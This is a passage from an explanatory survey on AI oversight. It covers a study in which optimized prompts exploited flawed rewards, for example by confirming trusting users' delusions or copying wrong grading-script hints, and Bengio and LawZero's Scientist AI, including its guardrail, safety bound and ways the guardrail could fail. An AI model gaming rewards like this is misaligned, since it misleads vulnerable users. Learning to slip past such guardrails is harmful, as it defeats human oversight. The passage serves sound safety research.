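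The closest work is Biddulph and Carroll's study of prompt optimization. Biddulph (2026) presented an early version in *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible*, where a commenter noted its strong similarity to imitative generalization and said they knew of no empirical work on Barnes's proposal. In the task that rewarded agreeing with trusting users' delusions, one of GEPA's prompts told the model to check each user's history, then debunk the delusion if the user tended to consult professionals and confirm it if the user acted on advice without question.

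Anyone who read this prompt would know what was wrong. In all three tasks, prompts that often led models to exploit the reward usually described the exploit. Models that had learned the exploit through reinforcement learning mentioned it less consistently in their chains of thought. When Biddulph and Carroll removed the objectionable instructions, the flawed reward generally fell, as expected, but performance on the intended objective improved because some of the remaining instructions were useful.

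These results support the idea that people can correct a system by editing what it has learned, but they leave much of Barnes's proposal untested. A language model did the editing, so the experiments don't measure human judgement. The interpreter was an ordinary language model that had not been trained to apply the prompt as a person would. If a model already exploited the reward before the optimization began, the prompt did not need to mention the exploit. This happened in an early version of one task, where the model was supposed to criticize its own work but often left the criticism out.

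The reviewer's job was also easier than it would be under imitative generalization, because the review came after the search. GEPA selected prompts only for reward, so nothing in the search favored bad instructions that looked innocent. If developers reran the search whenever a prompt failed the review, they would start to select for such instructions.

Even without it, some harmful instructions survived the editing. In the task with delusional users, the prompt still contained an instruction to use jargon such as "Quantum" and "Surveillance", which tended to make the model support users' beliefs with pseudoscience. In the task with misleading hints, one prompt described the model as "a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script", which made it more likely to copy the wrong answer when the hint was such a script. Biddulph thinks a careful person could spot lines like these, since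 each run produces only one prompt to read.

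## Predicting from plain-language statements: the Scientist AI proposal

Imitative generalization relies on people to judge how plausible a text is and what follows from it. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants to train a neural network to make both judgements. In June 2025 he launched the nonprofit LawZero in Montreal to build such a system, with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*

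In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed Scientist AI, a system that only explains and predicts. They worry that AI systems pick up goals nobody intended by imitating human writing or by learning to produce answers that earn rewards. In Scientist AI, one component would generate causal theories, and another would answer questions by averaging over them. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) revised the components and worked out the mathematics in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*.

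### Sentences as variables

In the 2026 design, every variable is a statement that is either true or false. "Yoshua uttered Hello" qualifies, but "Hello!" and "Red is the best color" don't. A neural network called the Predictor receives a condition x and a statement y, and returns Q(y | x), its estimate of the probability that y is true given that x is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the Predictor returns a probability of 0.05 that it will rain in Montreal on January 1, 2030.

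A language model also produces probabilities, but for which words come next. It may give "the Earth is flat" a high probability after "Some people insist that". The Predictor is supposed to estimate how likely it is that the Earth is flat.

Its target is the posterior that Bayes' rule gives for each statement:

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

Dₙ is a fixed set of n training records. P₀ is a prior over causal models, which are programs that specify what causes what. It gives shorter programs higher probability. Conditioning P₀ on Dₙ gives a posterior that nobody can compute exactly, so training can only bring Q, the Predictor's estimate, closer to it. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor honest if its answers are meant to approximate the posterior and nothing else. An honest Predictor can still be wrong, for example because it has too little data.

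### "Someone claimed x" and "x"

Most of the training data is text that people wrote, often to persuade or mislead. Before training, a step called contextualization rewrites each passage as a record of which source said it, where and when, unless it is a direct measurement, the output of a computer program or a proved theorem. Those remain plain statements. For example, the false claim that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward becomes the true statement that the Flat Earth Society made this claim in its FAQ in 2025.

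Contextualization is meant to stop repetition from turning a claim into a fact. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an internet flooded with the sentence "the Earth is flat". An ordinary language model trained on it would tend to repeat the sentence, whereas the Predictor would learn more about the people who write it. Contextualization is also meant to keep the Predictor from imitating human motives. If a text contains a plea not to be switched off, the Predictor has to explain why someone wrote it and is never trained to write such pleas itself.

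Whenever a record reports that someone claimed x, the system must include x itself among the possible explanations, because records of what people said would not by themselves teach the Predictor what is true. The Predictor gives x a probability, and training favours probabilities that help explain the records. If a drug works, that one fact can help explain a trial report, a patient's forum post and a memo expressing a rival company's concern.

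Bengio and colleagues state requirements for contextualization but give no algorithm. Their examples show that it won't be easy. They list "The Earth orbits the Sun" as a verified fact, but want published scientific theories recorded as claims, so that the current consensus remains open to doubt. Someone, or some other model, has to separate facts from claims across an enormous collection of text. A false statement recorded as a fact becomes part of the evidence for all the Predictor's other predictions.

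### One query from start to finish

In another of LawZero's examples, a user asks whether steps X, Y and Z would produce "at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin". The 55 and 30 percent figures below are from LawZero, and the other numbers are invented to show the calculation.

1. The Predictor can answer directly or with help from the Explainer, a trained model that proposes relevant unobserved statements. Here the Explainer proposes "Step Y destroys most of the toxin".
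2. The Predictor judges this statement and gives it a probability of 0.4. It also estimates that the procedure has a 0.1 chance of working if the statement is true and a 0.85 chance if it is false.
3. The system averages over the two cases: 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.85 = 0.55. With many statements there are too many cases to list, so it draws some at random and averages those.
4. Ordinary software called the Scaffold asks the Predictor how likely a harmful event is if the system releases this answer (30 percent) and if it withholds it (1 percent).
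5. The Scaffold compares these estimates as log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). The difference is ln(0.30/0.70) − ln(0.01/0.99), or about 3.7. If this reaches a threshold α, the user receives only the word "noprediction".

For a harmless question, the user would receive the 55 percent and could also see the statement about step Y.

### Why the Predictor should become accurate

Training minimizes a loss that is zero only when Q equals the posterior. Bengio and colleagues assume that, with enough computation, Q comes arbitrarily close to the posterior on almost all the queries it will receive. From this they prove that unjustified confidence becomes rare. With a tolerance of 0.1, for example, an answer is overconfident if Q is above 95 percent and the posterior is below 90, or if Q is below 5 percent and the posterior is above 10. Both cases require a gap of more than 5 points, and the assumption already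 implies that such gaps become rare.

The argument also assumes that at least one causal model the system can express is correct, that the data are informative about it, and that the same causal laws will hold in the future as in the past. Finally, it assumes that the Predictor understands statements as people intend them. Bengio and colleagues think this last assumption should be tested in any real system.

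### Why it should not try to steer the world

A forecaster can be accurate by making its forecasts come true. LawZero gives the example of a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup and then deliberately plays badly for Brazil. To avoid this incentive, training must never reward, penalize or select a Predictor because of what its answers bring about. Developers may not even choose between saved versions by checking which made forecasts that came true after release. Those outcomes can only be used as ordinary records in the dataset for a later training run. The Predictor can still answer questions about consequences, including the consequences of its own answers.

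Bengio and colleagues formalize this idea as consequence-invariance. Swapping future outcomes that the prior treats as equivalent should change nothing in the training except the labels. In their example, a number moves up or down by one at random, and the released forecasts influence the direction. A consequence-invariant Predictor cannot push the number towards 5 from both sides, because swapping up and down would turn this into a push towards −5. It can push the number towards 0, because the swap leaves 0 unchanged. The condition excludes only preferences that such a swap would change. A half-trained Predictor will almost certainly violate the condition through ordinary errors, so the requirement applies to the training process instead.

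### What the theorem bounds

Training passes through many imperfect Predictors and could produce a dangerous one by accident. The 2026 theorem limits the probability of this at any training step:

P(the Predictor is dangerous) ≤ C × R

A Predictor is dangerous if releasing its answers through the guardrail would raise the log-odds of a specified harmful event by more than a set amount, compared with never answering. If randomly initialized Predictors are grouped into narrow bands of similar training loss, R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band. C is an upper limit on the factor by which training can increase that share within a band. If R were one in a million and C were 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor would be at most 0.1 percent. If C were a million, the bound would be 100 percent and therefore useless.

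The proof only takes a weighted average over the bands, so the safety case depends on C and R being small. Nobody can compute either in practice. Bengio and colleagues argue that C should be small because training contains no signal that points towards dangerous Predictors, and that R should be small because serious harm requires many coordinated errors. They illustrate the second point with a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that would have to misjudge 100 messages for each of 100 users. If 1 percent of Predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They stress that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

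A network's errors are often far from independent, though. The guardrail compares two estimates from the same Predictor. If those estimates did not depend on whether the system had released an answer, they would be identical, so the guardrail would detect no added risk and let everything through. That single error could do what would otherwise take thousands of separate coincidences. The design addresses this by requiring that a minimum share of the training questions concern harm, but how well this works has to be tested. Red-teamers could refute a claim that R is small by finding many dangerous Predictors in one band. Confirming the claim is much harder, because random networks almost never have a loss as low as a trained network's, and nobody could collect enough that do to measure R in those low-loss bands.

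The theorem also measures harm by the posterior's estimate, which may differ from what would actually happen. If the data contain too little about some hazard, a Predictor can count as safe and still cause harm. Even a perfect copy of the posterior is safe only under a further assumption, because the acceptable risks of many individual answers can add up to a large risk. The theorem does not cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes, manipulated training data, several Predictors interacting, or agents built on top of Predictor. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) therefore describes the result as a formal case that depends on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. It also says LawZero is now researching agents built on top of Predictor.

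### What the sentences add

Because the variables are sentences, users can ask whether a claim is true separately from whether people would say it. Designers can describe a harmful event in ordinary language, and the Predictor can account for several readings of that description. People can also check the Explainer's specific statements. In the example, a chemist who knew that step Y does not damage the toxin could spot the mistake, but could not do so from the 55 percent figure alone.

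But the probabilities 0.4, 0.1 and 0.85 come from the Predictor's weights, and no sentence explains them. The Explainer could generate further statements about step Y, but the Predictor would have to assign probabilities to those too. Fornasiere and colleagues describe the readable causal claims as a bottleneck through which predictions must pass, but the later 2026 design also lets the Predictor make predictions without them. In the original proposal, Bengio and colleagues expected that intuitive answers to particular questions, which are often more precise, would generally remain uninterpretable.

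Most of what the Scientist AI learns from its data is therefore an opaque hypothesis, although its questions and some of its reasoning are readable. This avoids the problem Christiano and Barnes faced of fitting everything a large network knows into a text. It also means that the first premise of the oversight argument, that the text determines the predictions, is only partly true.

### How a statement keeps its meaning

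The Explainer and the Predictor train together, so a private code can develop between them. Bengio and colleagues reply that the training data anchor each statement's meaning. The same words express a possible fact and what people claim about it, so the Predictor has to interpret them in a way that fits paraphrases, translations, contradictions and measurements from many sources. A private meaning would fit this evidence less well and take more information to store. Where the meaning is still unclear, the Predictor should give an uncertain answer, which should make the guardrail more cautious.

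The reply is convincing for statements closely tied to measurements, but weaker for those that no record can confirm, such as what an agent intends, and a guardrail may need such statements. Suppose the Predictor came to treat "x" as meaning "well-informed people believe x". This reading is also compact and might explain what people write almost as well as the truth does. The Predictor would then repeat experts' errors as if they were facts. Bengio and colleagues assume that facts will usually explain the writing better, because facts cause beliefs. They suggest testing this by comparing the Predictor's answers about "x" with its answers about "someone claimed x", but the test can expose the substitution only where the testers know the experts are wrong.

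A related objection is that the network might contain knowledge that its statements leave out. Bengio and colleagues answer that the Explainer's statements must improve predictions, and that the loss penalizes a plausible argument whose probabilities don't support its conclusion. They concede that this is only a partial solution, because some of the network's knowledge may be impossible to put into words. They argue that a hidden planner would still have to make many coordinated errors to cause harm, so the safety case then depends on C and R being small.

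They also consider claims that may be neither true nor false, as some philosophers think moral claims are. Contextualization avoids this question, since "A said that torture is wrong" is true or false either way. But it does not guarantee that the system would arrive at moral truths.

Forecasts that affect their own outcomes raise a different difficulty. If the system announces that a bank has a 90 percent chance of failing, depositors may withdraw their money and make the forecast accurate. A forecast of 5 percent might have been just as accurate. The Predictor therefore estimates the outcome for each value q that the system could release, and the Scaffold looks for a value that satisfies

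q = Q( y | x, do(release q) )

where "do" marks the release as an action that can change the outcome. If several values qualify, the Scaffold chooses between them by explicit criteria, such as the lowest risk of harm. The system still makes a choice that affects the world, but it does so in code that people can inspect.

### Building a Scientist AI

The full design starts from random weights because a pretrained language model has already learned to imitate people. It therefore has to learn from contextualized data the general knowledge that most rule searches since 2023 have taken from pretrained models. Bengio and colleagues argue that contextualization removes no information, so the Predictor could in principle match a language model trained with the same data and computation, but they have not tested this. As an interim step, they planned in 2025 to fine-tune existing language models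 to write short explanations and estimate risks, so that the models could serve as guardrails.

Fornasiere and colleagues described the work as under way in March 2026. According to LawZero (2026), the chipmaker NVIDIA donated computing resources that July for training and evaluating core components at scale. The formal safety case proposes experiments but reports no results from a trained Scientist AI. The only experiment on LawZero's *Research* page in late November 2026 tested ordinary language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers disturbed the models' activations at one sentence and asked the models which sentence it was. The models often answered with perfect accuracy.
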